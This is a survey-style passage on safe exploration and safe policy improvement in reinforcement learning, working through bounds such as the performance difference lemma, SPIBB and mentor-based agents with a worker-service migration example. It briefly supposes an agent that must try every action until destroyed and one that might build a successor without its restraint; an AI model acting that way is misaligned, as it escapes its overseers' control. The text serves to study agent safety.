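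In *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs*, Yu, Baek and Lee (2026) study a learner that is never restarted and must keep its long-run average cost within a limit. Its regret and violation are both of order T^(2/3), where T now counts steps. Good steps can cancel bad ones in the violation total.

Instead of the restart, they assume that the MDP is weakly communicating, meaning that the agent can travel between any two states except those it eventually leaves for good under every policy. The migration breaks this assumption because an agent can stay at 4 workers or fewer forever but cannot get back there from 5.

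## Changing a policy without making it worse

The no-worse guarantee doesn't require a cost signal or a cap, which algorithms that limit expected cost need in addition to the reward. It would let an operator with an acceptable policy improve it in steps, with each new policy at least as good as the last. Most proofs that such a step is safe start from the performance difference lemma, an identity Kakade and Langford published in 2002.

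### The performance difference lemma

The lemma uses the advantage of an action, A_π(s, a). This is the average return from taking action a once in state s and then following policy π, minus the average return from following π from s onwards. Let π be the policy that keeps the current number of workers. With the earlier rewards (0.6 an hour for four workers, 0.8 for five, nothing during the migration) and γ = 0.9, staying at four is worth 6 and migrating to five is worth 7.2, so the advantage of "add" at four is 1.2.

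For any two policies π and π′ that begin in the same state,

V(π′) − V(π) = 1/(1 − γ) · E_π′[ A_π(s, a) ],

where E_π′ is the average over the states and actions that π′ visits, with weight (1 − γ)γ^t on step t.

To derive the lemma, follow π′ from the starting state s₀ and write r_t for the reward at step t. The differences γ^(t+1)·V_π(s_{t+1}) − γ^t·V_π(s_t), added up over all steps, cancel in pairs and leave −V_π(s₀). Therefore

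Σ_t γ^t·r_t − V_π(s₀) = Σ_t γ^t·( r_t + γ·V_π(s_{t+1}) − V_π(s_t) ).

Given s_t and a_t, the average of the bracket over the random next state is A_π(s_t, a_t). Averaging both sides over runs of π′ gives the lemma.

In the example, suppose π′ migrates at once and then keeps five workers. It is in state 4 only at step 0, which has weight 0.1, and the action it takes there has advantage 1.2. After that it takes the same actions as π, which have zero advantage. The lemma gives (1/0.1) × 0.1 × 1.2 = 1.2, which is the difference between the value of π′, 7.2, and the value of π, 6.

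The right-hand side averages the old policy's advantages over the states that the new policy visits, but a learner that has run only the old policy has good estimates only for the states that the old policy visits. Sandhu and Parr (2026), in *Approximate Next Policy Sampling*, call this a "chicken-and-egg" problem. If the service has never run more than four workers, for example, its estimate for state 5 rests on no data. If that estimate is 8 but the true value is 1 because the new layout works badly, the greedy policy, which takes the action with the highest estimated value in every state, migrates and earns 0.9 where the old policy earned 6.

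### Mixing in a little of the greedy policy

Kakade and Langford's solution, conservative policy iteration, keeps the new policy so close to the old one that both visit nearly the same states. The new policy follows the greedy policy with a small probability α at each step and the old policy otherwise:

π_new = (1 − α)·π + α·π_greedy.

The old policy's own actions have an average advantage of zero, so only the greedy share contributes to the gain. Let G be the average advantage of the greedy policy over the states that the old policy visits. The learner can estimate G from the data it has. The states that π_new visits differ slightly from these. Because π_new departs from the old policy with probability at most α per step, the two sets of visit frequencies differ by at most 2αγ/(1 − γ) in total. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no advantage exceeds 1/(1 − γ). Putting these limits into the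 lemma gives

V(π_new) − V(π) ≥ α/(1 − γ) · ( G − 2αγ/(1 − γ)² ).

The gain grows in proportion to α and the possible loss in proportion to α², so a small enough α always yields an improvement when G is positive. If the learner's greedy policy is only approximately greedy, its error also comes off G. The guaranteed gain is largest at

α = G·(1 − γ)² / (4γ),

and it stays positive up to twice that value.

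At γ = 0.99, G cannot exceed 100, so the best α is at most 100 × 0.0001 / 3.96, or 0.2525%. It is below 0.25%, the limit Sandhu and Parr give, whenever G is below 99. Most advantages are much smaller than 99. In the worker service, staying at four is worth 60 and staying at five is worth 80, so "add" has an advantage of 0.99 × 80 − 60 = 19.2. The best α is then 0.048%, which guarantees a gain of 0.47, while switching policies at once would gain 19.2.

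Because the policy applies this small step every hour, a service that follows the mixed policy for a year has a 98.6% chance of migrating at some point. "Conservative" here means that the policy's action probabilities change little, which does not limit the chance that the agent eventually takes an irreversible action.

### Safe policy iteration, TRPO and PPO

The bound is so strict because it assumes the worst about both the advantages and the change in visits. Pirotta, Restelli and their co-authors introduced safe policy iteration in 2013 to use less pessimistic quantities. Their reasoning starts from the same observation: as *Safe Policy Iteration* puts it, estimates made under one policy predict another policy's performance well when the two visit similar states, and similar policies do. The bound replaces the largest possible advantage with the spread Δ between the greedy policy's highest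 and lowest advantage across states. It also measures how much the greedy policy really differs from the old one, as a quantity D. D is the sum of the absolute differences in action probabilities, averaged over the states that the old policy visits. In the notation above,

V(π_new) − V(π) ≥ α·G/(1 − γ) − α²·γ·D·Δ / (2(1 − γ)²).

For the worker service, suppose the greedy policy differs from the old one only by adding a worker at 4. Then D = 2, because all the probability at 4 moves from "keep" to "add", and Δ = 19.2. The best α rises from 0.048% to 0.51%, and the guaranteed gain rises from 0.47 to 4.8. When the greedy policy agrees with the old one in most states, D is even smaller and the permitted step is larger.

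Trust region policy optimisation, or TRPO, which Schulman and colleagues published in 2015, drops the mixture. The new policy can be any policy whose action probabilities stay close to the old ones in every state. Closeness here is the total variation distance x, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. The argument for the mixture carries over, with G now the new policy's own average advantage over the old policy's states:

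V(π_new) − V(π) ≥ G/(1 − γ) − 4γ·x²·A_max / (1 − γ)²,

where A_max is the largest advantage in absolute value. Neural networks cannot easily represent a mixture of all their earlier versions, so this form suits them better. As a practical measure of distance, TRPO uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which limits the total variation distance from above. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) imitates TRPO more cheaply. Its training objective stops rewarding a change once the ratio between an action's new and old probability leaves a narrow range, such as 0.8 to 1.2.

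In practice, the algorithms take steps far larger than the proof allows. Sandhu and Parr cite 2020 measurements by Engstrom and colleagues, in which TRPO and PPO held the average KL divergence between successive policies at around 0.05. They call this at least 20 times too large to guarantee improvement. That factor matches 0.05 divided by the limit of 0.0025, but 0.05 is a KL divergence and the limit is a total variation distance. The gap is probably wider when both are measured as total variation distance. For example, changing a policy from choosing two actions equally often to choosing them 65% and 35% of the time gives a KL divergence of about 0.05 and a total variation distance of 0.15, which is 60 times the limit. A later algorithm, Muesli, favours policies within a total variation distance of 0.46, at which the bound places no limit on the loss.

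TRPO and PPO often work well despite this, because real problems are rarely as bad as the worst case in the proof. But that evidence is empirical. The 2002 theorem is not a reason to trust a PPO update, because the update does not meet one of the theorem's conditions.

### Gathering data where the next policy will go

Sandhu and Parr change the training data instead of limiting the size of the policy change. If the learner trains its value estimates on states that the next policy will visit, the estimates are accurate on the states where the lemma uses them.

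The algorithm keeps a target policy fixed while a behavioural policy acts and collects data. In each round, the learner uses these data to estimate the target policy's value and make small improvements to the behavioural policy. When the value estimates stop changing, the behavioural policy becomes the new target. One update can therefore change the target a great deal, because it combines many small steps.

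The guarantee requires two things in the round when the target changes. The behavioural policy must have almost settled, so that its last update moved its action probabilities by at most m(1 − γ) in every state, for some small m. The average error of the value estimates on the collected data must also be at most ε. No single estimate may be off by more than 1/(1 − γ). Then

V(new target) − V(old target) ≥ 1/(1 − γ) · ( G − ε − 2m/(1 − γ) ),

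where G is the estimated advantage of the new target over the states that it visits itself. At γ = 0.99 and G = 19.2, with perfect value estimates, m must be below 0.096. The last update may then change the behavioural policy by less than 0.096% in any state. The small-step condition is about as strict as in conservative policy iteration, but it applies to the last step of a series and leaves the total change unlimited.

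A learner cannot measure ε or check every state, so the algorithm uses the stability of its value estimates as a stand-in. Sandhu and Parr added it to PPO and tested it on 16 Atari games. The version that waits for stable estimates had a better average final score than PPO in 11 games. It was better by a statistically significant margin in six and significantly worse in none. Its updates to the target policy were about twice as large as PPO's. On simulated robots, its median score was almost the same as PPO's. In a small maze of four rooms, PPO overestimated the value of rarely visited squares and its performance collapsed partway through training, while the new method reached the best policy.

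The method helps less with safe exploration because its guarantee compares one target policy with the next, while the agent acts according to the behavioural policy. The theorem does not limit how badly the behavioural policy may perform in the meantime. The agent has to migrate the service to observe the reward for running five workers, so the proof that the new target policy is better would come only after that irreversible step.

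### Value estimates that never overstate

The bounds above also need accurate estimates for essentially every state-action pair. In large problems the learner cannot store a separate number for each pair, so it has to use a function with fewer parameters, which cannot fit all the values at once. *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration Beyond the Tabular Case* (Eshwar, Thoppe and colleagues, 2025) recovers part of the guarantee by requiring estimates that are never too high.

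For the current policy π, the learner accepts an estimate f only if f(s, a) is at most the reward plus γ times the average of f at the next state and action. This keeps f from exceeding the true value. For four workers at γ = 0.9, the condition is f ≤ 0.6 + 0.9·f, so f can be at most 6, which is the true value of staying at four. The learner also requires that no value fall below its previous estimate. Among the functions that satisfy both conditions, it picks the one furthest from the previous estimate.

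The estimates can therefore never fall from one iteration to the next, and each is a certified lower limit on the current policy's true return. The cautious version of the algorithm mixes in the greedy policy, as conservative policy iteration does, and its improvement bound generalises the one for safe policy iteration. The guaranteed improvement is relative to the certified limit. Suppose the old policy truly earns 10, the certified limit is 6, and the bound guarantees a gain of 1. The new policy is then guaranteed to earn only 7, so it could earn up to 3 less than the old one. Eshwar and colleagues acknowledge that they would prefer to compare with the true value, but it is not available to a learner that uses approximation. If the function class allows no improvement that meets the conditions, the algorithm keeps the current policy.

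In an inventory problem with 50 states and 50 actions, the learner had 75 parameters to represent 2,500 values. The version with full greedy steps had the best average final performance, ahead of conservative policy iteration, although the latter's estimates were more accurate. The theory assumes that the learner can compute with the transition model. For simulated robots, Eshwar and colleagues turned the conditions into a penalty during training, and the estimates sometimes violated the conditions early on.

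### Improving a policy from logged data

A learner can avoid trying out intermediate policies by working from logs of the old one. It then has to decide which differences between the logs and its baseline are real. The obvious method, which builds an MDP from the observed frequencies and computes the best policy for it, goes wrong where data are sparse. For example, if the logs contain only one case of a worker being removed during a busy hour, and traffic happened to drop just then, then in the estimated MDP traffic always drops after a worker is removed at a busy time.

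Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, let the new policy differ from the baseline only where the logs contain enough examples. Their algorithm, SPIBB, works as follows:

1. Count how often each state-action pair occurs in the logs, and mark every pair with fewer than N occurrences as uncertain.
2. In each state, give every uncertain action the same probability as the baseline gives it.
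3. Put the remaining probability on the well-sampled action that has the highest value in the estimated MDP.
4. Recompute the values under this policy and repeat until the policy stops changing.

Suppose that at 3 workers the baseline keeps the number 90% of the time, adds a worker 8% of the time and removes one 2% of the time. After 5,000 visits, the logs would contain about 4,500 examples of keeping, 400 of adding and 100 of removing. With a threshold of N = 200 examples, only removing is uncertain. SPIBB leaves its probability at 2% and puts the other 98% on keeping or adding, whichever it estimates to be better. A relaxed version of the algorithm can also lower the probability of an uncertain action, so it could stop removing workers. This version has no proven safety guarantee, but it did better than the original in most tests.

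The rule strongly protects the worker service from the migration. If the baseline never adds a worker at 4, the count is zero, so the new policy never adds one there either. Even a baseline that sometimes migrates produces at most one example per service, so logs from a single service could never reach the threshold.

The theorem says that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy's return is at least the baseline's minus

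ζ = 4V_max/(1 − γ) · √( (2/N)·ln(2·S·A·2^S/δ) ) − (estimated gain),

where V_max is the largest possible return in absolute value, S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and the estimated gain is the new policy's advantage over the baseline in the estimated MDP. Setting the estimated gain to zero and solving for N gives

N = 32·V_max² / (ζ²(1 − γ)²) · ln(2·S·A·2^S/δ).

For 25 states and 4 actions, with V_max = 1, γ = 0.95 and δ = ζ = 0.1, the fraction is 1.28 million and the logarithm is 24.9, so N is about 31.9 million. There are 100 state-action pairs, so the logs would have to contain at least 3.2 billion steps before SPIBB could change the policy everywhere.

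Laroche and colleagues tested SPIBB on a grid of this size with thresholds of around 20. The agent moved in the direction it chose 75% of the time, the baseline earned 0.4, and the best policy earned 0.6. They generated 100,000 sets of logs and measured the average result and the average over the worst 1% of runs. The obvious method improved on the baseline on average but learned some disastrous policies, even from large logs. SPIBB's average over the worst 1% stayed at or above the baseline except at low thresholds and with very few data.

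That is good evidence that the rule works on such grids, but it does not come from the theorem. With N = 20, the formula allows a loss of 126 on a problem where no return exceeds 1. Losses within the tolerance can also add up if an operator uses each new policy as the next baseline. At ζ = 0.1, four updates could reduce the return from 0.4 to zero without violating any of the four guarantees.

### An incorrect proof and smaller data requirements

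In 2019, Nadjahi and colleagues softened the rule with Soft-SPIBB, which lets the policy change at every state-action pair, but by less where there is less data. They believed they had proved it safe, and Simão and colleagues repeated the claim. Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues showed in *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* (2022) that the proof relies on an assumption that often fails.

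The assumption requires the next state-action pair to be, on average, at most κ times as uncertain as the current one, for some κ below 1/γ. Uncertainty is proportional to one over the square root of the number of visits. Scholl and colleagues consider a state with a single action that leads to one of n final states with equal probability. Each final state gets about 1/n of the first state's visits, so its uncertainty is about √n times as large. Two final states are enough to break the assumption for any discount factor γ above 0.71. On randomly generated MDPs, Scholl and colleagues found no combination of baseline and data set that satisfied it for any γ above 0.6.

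The repaired algorithm also requires that, in every state, the new policy's actions have an average value at least as high as the baseline's, as estimated from returns in the logs. The loss is then at most ε·G_max/(1 − γ) with probability at least 1 − δ, where ε sets how far the policy may move and G_max is the largest return. The proof assumes that the returns used for each estimate are independent.

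On a river-boat problem with 25 states and 5 actions, Scholl and colleagues chose ε to allow a loss of 8 from a baseline that earns 29.5. After a million logged steps, the worst 1% of runs averaged 32.1, or 35.4 with a confidence interval that accounts for the variance of the returns. The optimal policy earns 43.1. They left the original SPIBB out of this test because it would have needed about two million visits to each state-action pair for the same tolerance.

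Much of that requirement comes from the term 2^S, which allows for an action that could lead to any of the S states. *More for Less* (Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues, 2023) removes this term by splitting each transition into a series of yes-or-no questions about whether the agent went to the first possible next state, then, if not, whether it went to the second, and so on. Each answer has a single unknown probability, which is easier to estimate than a whole distribution. The questions add artificial states to the MDP, but the number of these states appears only inside the logarithm. SPIBB itself does not change, because the questions are used only in the proof. A second version of the bound uses the exact distribution of each yes-or-no probability given the data, and needs even fewer examples.

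| Bound | Visits per pair, 25 states | Visits per pair, 100 states |
|---|---|---|
| SPIBB (2019) | 31.9 million | 100 million |
| Yes-or-no questions (2023) | 17.4 million | 20.9 million |
| Yes-or-no questions, exact distribution (2023) | 12.5 million | 15.9 million |

The figures are for 4 actions, V_max = 1, γ = 0.95 and δ = ζ = 0.1. Wienhöft and colleagues call these figures infeasible in practice. They therefore ran SPIBB with a small threshold, computed the loss it permits, and used their own bounds to find the lower threshold that permits the same loss. On the 25-state grid, the policy began to improve with logs about half as large when they used the lower threshold.

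*Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (Engelen, Pérez and Suilen, 2025) reduces the data needed much further by using knowledge about the problem. On a slippery grid, for example, the chance of slipping may be the same on every square. If the operator knows which transitions share a probability, the learner can pool their examples, and each state-action pair reaches the threshold sooner. A separate step removes actions that cannot be optimal whatever the probabilities are. Each technique cut the data needed by a factor of about 100 on some test problems and had no effect on others.

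In several tests, the worst runs ended with a policy that performed worse than the old one. Pooling made this worse because one wrong estimate then affects many state-action pairs. Engelen and colleagues point out that these losses were within the tolerance. But with a threshold of 200, the tolerance on one problem was about 2,895, so staying within it guarantees little.

Pooling can also remove the protection against the migration. Suppose the operator assumes starting a worker succeeds with the same probability at every size. The many examples of "add" at 2 and 3 workers then also count for "add" at 4, which nobody has tried. SPIBB may now choose it, and the only remaining safeguard is the operator's model, if it shows that state 5 has no way back.

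### Keeping total reward close to a baseline's

Logged data cannot tell a learner about actions that the baseline avoids. Conservative exploration lets the learner try them, on condition that its total reward so far stays close to what the baseline would have earned. The idea comes from bandit problems, which have only one state, and Garcelon and colleagues extended it to finite MDPs in 2020. With probability at least 1 − δ, after every episode t,

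V(π₁) + … + V(π_t) ≥ (1 − a)·t·V(baseline),

where π_k is the policy in episode k and a is the share of the baseline's reward that the operator is willing to give up.

Before each episode, the learner computes an optimistic policy, as UCRL2 does, and a pessimistic estimate of what that policy will earn. If the total would satisfy the condition even at the pessimistic estimate, the learner runs the optimistic policy. Otherwise it runs the baseline, which adds to the slack. Suppose the baseline keeps four workers and earns 14.4 a day, with a = 0.1. Each day on the baseline adds 1.44 of slack, and a day that earns nothing uses 12.96 of it. Nine baseline days therefore build up enough slack for one experimental day, even if the learner assumes that day will earn nothing.

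Conservative exploration lets good episodes offset bad ones, whereas S-OPS keeps its cost cap in every episode. After a long period without bad episodes, the learner has enough slack for many very bad ones in a row.

Like the S-OPS guarantee, this one fails if the learner cannot return to the baseline. After 100 baseline days the slack is 144, more than enough for one bad day, so the learner may try the migration. If the new layout earns only 2.4 a day, the slack shrinks by 10.56 a day. The total falls below the limit on the 14th day and stays there, because the learner cannot return to four workers.

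### When the average rises and a rare disaster becomes likelier

All these methods compare average returns. In *Smoothing Policies and Safe Policy Gradients*, Papini, Pirotta and Restelli (2019) choose the step size and the amount of data so that each policy update is an improvement with high probability. They explicitly state the underlying assumption that the reward encodes all danger. Under that assumption, if the first policy is safe and no later policy is worse, every policy in the series is safe.

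Suppose the worker service earns a reward of 14.4 a day under its current policy and has a 1 in 100,000 chance each day of permanently losing customer data. A new policy skips the nightly copy of the database, which raises the reward to 16 a day and the daily chance of losing the data to 1 in 1,000. The reward function counts a loss as −500, so the added risk lowers the expected reward by 0.00099 × 500, or about 0.5 a day. The new policy is still better by about 1.1 a day on average. It therefore passes any no-worse test, even with perfect knowledge of the MDP, although it raises the chance of losing the data within a year from 0.4% to 31%.

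The performance difference lemma shows that a disaster affects a policy's average reward by its size multiplied by how often it happens, so frequent small gains can outweigh it. The new policy comes out worse than the baseline only if the penalty for losing data exceeds about 1,616, the reward the baseline earns over 112 days, so the operator has to decide how large that penalty should be.

A larger penalty increases the number of examples SPIBB needs, which grows with the square of the largest possible return. A penalty that makes this return 100 times larger requires 10,000 times as many examples for the same tolerance. With the thresholds people use in practice, the logs may not contain the disaster. If the baseline sometimes skips the copy and the logs hold 200 examples of this, there is an 82% chance that none of them ended in a loss. In that case, SPIBB treats the action as well tested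 and free of risk. Logs with the 31.9 million examples the theorem requires in the 25-state case would reveal the danger, but they would also record about 32,000 losses of data.

The worst-case results in the SPIBB experiments do not cover this risk either. The worst 1% are the runs with the most misleading logs. For each run on the grids, Laroche and colleagues computed the learned policy's expected return, which averages over its good and bad days. An operator can limit the disaster itself by putting a separate cap on the expected number of losses. The new policy would exceed a cap of 1 in 10,000 a day, whatever it earned.

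## Why safe exploration needs prior knowledge or outside help

Every guarantee described so far relies on something the agent did not learn itself, such as a safe seed, a baseline, a transition model or a set of logs. The "Heaven or Hell" problem shows why an agent needs at least one of these.

### Two worlds that look the same

Suppose that the worker service, now at 4 workers, can migrate to either of two new data layouts, A and B, and cannot undo either migration. In one possible world, A works badly and earns 0.1 an hour for ever, while B earns 0.8. In the other world, A earns 0.8 and B earns 0.1. Staying at 4 earns 0.6 in both. The argument has four premises:

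- Nothing the agent can observe before it migrates differs between the two worlds.
- A bad migration is permanent.
- The agent must be safe in each world, and not only on average over the two.
- Only a migration can earn more than 0.6 an hour.

The agent's observations are the same in both worlds until it migrates, so it behaves the same way in both until then. Let a and b be the probabilities that it migrates to A and to B. It ends up with the bad layout with probability a in the first world and b in the second. If it is certain to migrate, a + b = 1, so at least one of the two is at least 1/2. Choosing by a fair coin toss gives exactly 1/2 in both worlds, and no other rule that is certain to migrate has a better worst case.

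A guarantee with failure probability δ requires both a and b to be at most δ. At δ = 0.05, the agent can migrate with probability at most 10%. With probability at least 90%, it stays at 4 forever and gives up the higher reward, whichever world it is in.

*Evolving Robustness--Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs* (2026) analyses a similar problem with one safe action and one exploratory action. Trying the exploratory action once would reveal which world the agent is in, while the safe action gives no information. An agent that always plans for the pessimistic end of its beliefs may therefore never try the exploratory action, and its regret then grows in proportion to time. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) measures the effect of caution on regret in a choice between two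 options, where the better-looking one sometimes loses 1,000 if the world is risky. When only 1% of worlds were risky, an agent that guarded against the worst case had substantially higher regret than ordinary Bayesian agents.

### How the earlier methods escape

SafeMDP and its successors assume that neighbouring states have similar safety values, so a safety measurement at 3 workers gives information about safety at 4 workers. SPIBB changes a policy only where the logs contain many examples of an action, so somebody has already taken the risk of trying it. In both cases, the agent has information that helps it distinguish a world where an action is safe from one where it is dangerous before trying the action itself.

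The algorithms that cap expected cost assume that the environment resets after every episode, so no mistake is permanent. The baseline policy gives the agent an acceptable way to act while it learns. Moldovan and Abbeel do not require safety in every possible MDP, because they average the probability that the agent can return to its starting state over a belief about which MDP it is in.

Some of these methods also use a lower standard of success. SafeMDP, for example, aims to certify only the states from which the agent can return, so an agent that refuses both layouts still meets its standard.

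### Agents that insist on becoming optimal

An agent could keep exploring until it finds the best behaviour, whatever its environment is like. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove a result about what happens to such an agent. Their environments need not be MDPs and can be any computable rule that gives the probabilities of the next observation and reward from the whole history so far.

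An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every such environment, the gap between the best achievable value and the agent's own value shrinks to zero with probability 1. The weak version requires this only of the average gap over time. Both definitions calculate the best achievable value from the agent's current position, so an agent in a trap is counted as optimal, just as an agent in Hell is under the redefined regret. *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021) calls this a serious weakness and gives it as one reason authors usually assume ergodicity.

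The theorem needs one assumption about the true environment, which Cohen and colleagues call No Heaven: no behaviour leads to near-maximal reward for ever. Under this assumption, with probability 1, any given event either happens to a strongly asymptotically optimal agent or becomes inaccessible to it. An event is inaccessible when the agent no longer has recurring, recognisable opportunities to bring it about with at least some fixed probability. If the event is the agent's own destruction, Cohen and colleagues call an agent that has lost access to it incapacitated, because an agent in the real world that cannot even destroy itself has lost most of its powers.

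The proof uses a lemma that the agent must try everything. Suppose the agent has tried some course of action 99 times without benefit. Some computable environment matches the true one up to that point but gives maximal reward forever after the 100th attempt. The agent's experience is equally consistent with both environments. If it never made the 100th attempt, it would fall short of the optimum forever in the second environment, contradicting the assumption that it is optimal in every computable environment. The same reasoning applies to every later attempt, so the agent repeats the course of action infinitely often, as long as the opportunity keeps coming up.

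If each attempt has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent, the chance of surviving 1,000 attempts is at most 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%, and it goes to zero as attempts continue. The result is nearly the same for weakly optimal agents, except that the opportunity must come up in a positive fraction of all steps. The three best-known asymptotically optimal agents, Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq, try everything even where the No Heaven assumption fails.

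One objection is that the class of environments is too broad, since few engineers would want an agent to allow for the possibility that the 100th attempt at something leads to paradise. Cohen and colleagues reply that they want results about advanced agents in the real world, which is not a finite, fully observed MDP. The objection does limit the theorem, but the underlying difficulty also arises in small finite MDPs, such as the choice between layouts A and B.

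Another response is to give up the aim. A Bayesian agent that maximises expected reward under its prior may stop exploring, and Cohen and colleagues think this is reasonable. In their example, one action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 afterwards, and the agent assigns a probability of 1/2 to that time never coming. With γ = 0.9, testing the second action once at the start has an expected value of 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never testing it. After a failed test at step 100, another test has an expected value of at most about 0.455, so the agent should stop testing. It will then miss any later improvement. Such an agent is also not safe by construction, because its prior determines whether it avoids traps.

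### Matching a mentor

Cohen and colleagues' own answer is to aim for a lower benchmark than the optimum, the performance of a mentor. Their agent, Mentee, never explores by itself. It sometimes hands control to the mentor, with a probability that depends on how much it expects to learn from watching. Since its prior contains finite uncertainty, it has only a finite amount to learn, and the probability of handing over goes to zero. In the limit, Mentee's value is at least the mentor's.

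Cohen and colleagues tested Mentee on a 10 by 10 grid where each square had a 20% chance of holding a trap that gives a reward of −30 for ever. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more reward than its mentor and all three asymptotically optimal agents, while handing control to the mentor on about 7% of steps. The proof shows only that Mentee's exploration is as safe as the mentor. Mentee can still generalise badly and enter a trap while pursuing reward on its own, and Cohen and colleagues say its overall safety is not guaranteed.

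*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) closes part of that gap by making the agent averse to novelty. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior allows for a reward as low as −L. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has, by its own estimate, little to gain from trying something new and much to lose. A mentor takes over whenever the agent's predicted value falls to −1 or below. A mentor also takes over at random times, less and less often, so that the agent can learn from it.

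Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent's regret against its best mentor grows only slightly faster than T^(2/3). They also prove that if L is at least 2^(K(E)+C), the agent never causes an event E on its own before a mentor has caused it. Here K(E) is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises E, and C is a constant. A short program can recognise the event "the service has more than four workers for the first time", so with a large enough L the agent would leave the migration to a mentor.

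Protecting against an event requires an L that doubles with each extra bit in the event's description. The bound on the number of steps the agent spends under a mentor for safety reasons grows in proportion to L. For L = 1,000, γ = 0.9 and an environment that takes 1,000 bits to describe, that bound is about 6.9 million steps. Ebtekar and Cohen add that nobody can compute the agent exactly, that it avoids harmless novelty as well as dangerous novelty, and that it might build a successor without the same restraint.

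### Learning by analogy

An agent can also learn about an action from similar ones it has already tried. In *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies*, Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter use this information instead of the advance knowledge about transitions that SafeMDP and Moldovan and Abbeel's agent need. Their algorithm, ASE, works in a finite MDP with unknown, random transitions and known rewards, where a negative reward marks a dangerous action.

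The operator supplies an analogy between state-action pairs that specifies how their next states correspond and gives a distance Δ that limits how far their transition probabilities can differ. Δ ranges from 0, for identical probabilities, to 2, for no overlap. For example, "add" at 2 workers and "add" at 3 could be analogous, with 3 workers after the first corresponding to 4 after the second, so trials of one count as evidence about the other.

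ASE starts from a safe seed whose states the agent can travel between. It certifies a new pair only if it can also establish a safe path back to the set already certified. The theorem relies on three further conditions:

- Every possible transition has a probability of at least τ, which the agent knows. Otherwise it could never rule out a disastrous result that it had not yet seen. A next state with probability 5% stays unseen through 90 trials about 1% of the time.
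- Every pair on the way back from a newly certifiable action has an analogue in the certified set at a distance of at most τ/4.
- The agent can travel between any two states of a connected safe region in a reasonable time.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the agent then never takes a dangerous action, however long it runs. There is also a polynomial bound on the number of steps on which it does more than ε worse than the best policy that keeps a way back. That bound is loose. With 8 states, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, and ignoring constant factors, the formula requires at least 36 million trials of a state-action pair before the agent treats it as fully explored.

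In two small simulated games, a grid of islands and a platform game, ASE and the other algorithms restricted to certified actions entered no unsafe states. Three standard algorithms without the restriction entered between 83 and 5,016 unsafe states on average. ASE also took far fewer suboptimal steps than the other restricted algorithms, because it expands the certified set only in directions that might lead to more reward.

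ASE's safety guarantee depends on the analogies being correct. "Remove" at 5 workers does nothing, while "remove" at 4 leads to 3, so the correct distance between them is 2 and one offers no evidence about the other. If an operator set the distance to 0, ASE would wrongly treat the migration as reversible and certify it.

### Asking for help in unfamiliar states

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) combines a mentor with a notion of similarity. At each step the agent receives an input and either acts or asks the mentor, who shows the action they would take. The payoff of an action is the probability that it avoids catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened before. The product of the payoffs over all T steps is the probability of avoiding catastrophe, and regret is the mentor's product minus the agent's.

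The goal is for this regret to go to zero as T grows. It would not be enough for the average chance of catastrophe to go to zero. If the chance at each step is 1/√T, the average goes to zero as T grows, but an agent that runs for 10,000 steps faces a 1% chance at every step and is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. The agent never sees the payoffs, because in practice it can see only whether a catastrophe has happened.

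Their first theorem shows that if the number of questions grows more slowly than T, the worst-case regret of any algorithm goes to 1, even when the mentor is perfectly safe. The proof divides the range of inputs into many sections and makes one of two actions slightly dangerous in each. Asking about one section gives no information about the others, so the agent has to guess in most of them. With a million steps, 10,000 sections and 1,000 questions, each wrong guess carries an average risk of only about 1 in 40,000, but the agent makes some 450,000 of them, so its chance of getting through all the steps safely is about 0.001%.

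The positive theorem also requires the mentor's policy to belong to a known class that would be learnable if no mistake were catastrophic. This means the class has finite Littlestone dimension, or it has finite VC dimension and the inputs do not concentrate too heavily in small regions. Both dimensions measure how many different patterns of behaviour the class can produce.

The theorem also assumes that using the action the mentor chose for input x′ at a different input x raises the chance of catastrophe by at most L times the distance between the two inputs. The agent does not need to know L, only how far the current input is from those it has asked about.

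The algorithm keeps a weighted set of candidate policies, follows a policy drawn from the set, and updates the weights when the mentor answers a question. It also asks the mentor whenever the current input is too far from every earlier input where the mentor chose the same action as the policy. The weights limit the number of mistakes, and the distance rule limits the loss from each one. For one-dimensional inputs and a million steps, ignoring constants and logarithms, the agent asks about 100,000 questions and makes about 100 mistakes with a loss of at most 0.0001 each, for a total of 0.01.

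With n dimensions, the regret shrinks like T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the number of questions grows like T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). At n = 10, this is about 720,000 questions in a million steps, so the agent becomes independent very slowly.

The inputs can come from an unbounded space because the agent asks a question when it meets a distant input, so it does not need to cover the space in advance. The number of questions grows with the nth power of the spread of the inputs that occur, but the bound on regret does not depend on the spread. If the inputs keep spreading quickly, the agent may have to ask all the time. For n = 1 and a million steps, the bound on questions gives no useful limit once the spread exceeds about 10.

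### Carrying the result to irreversible MDPs

That model compares the mentor and the agent on the same inputs. In an MDP, the agent's own actions determine which states it meets, so a mistake can reduce its reward long afterwards. Plaut and colleagues (2025) therefore let the mentor and the agent start from the same state and run separately, then compare their total rewards. If the mentor reaches Heaven and the agent reaches Hell, the agent's regret grows by the full difference in reward at every step.

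They build their algorithm by three reductions:

1. Start with a standard learner that hears the right answer at every step. Let it hear the answer only with probability k/T, where k is the expected number of such questions. Its regret grows by a factor of at most T/k.
2. Add the rule of asking in unfamiliar states, meaning those farther than ε from any earlier question with the same answer. The total added chance of catastrophe is then at most L·ε times the number of mistakes.
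3. Run the same algorithm in the MDP. Its regret there is at most T + 1 times the bound from the previous step.

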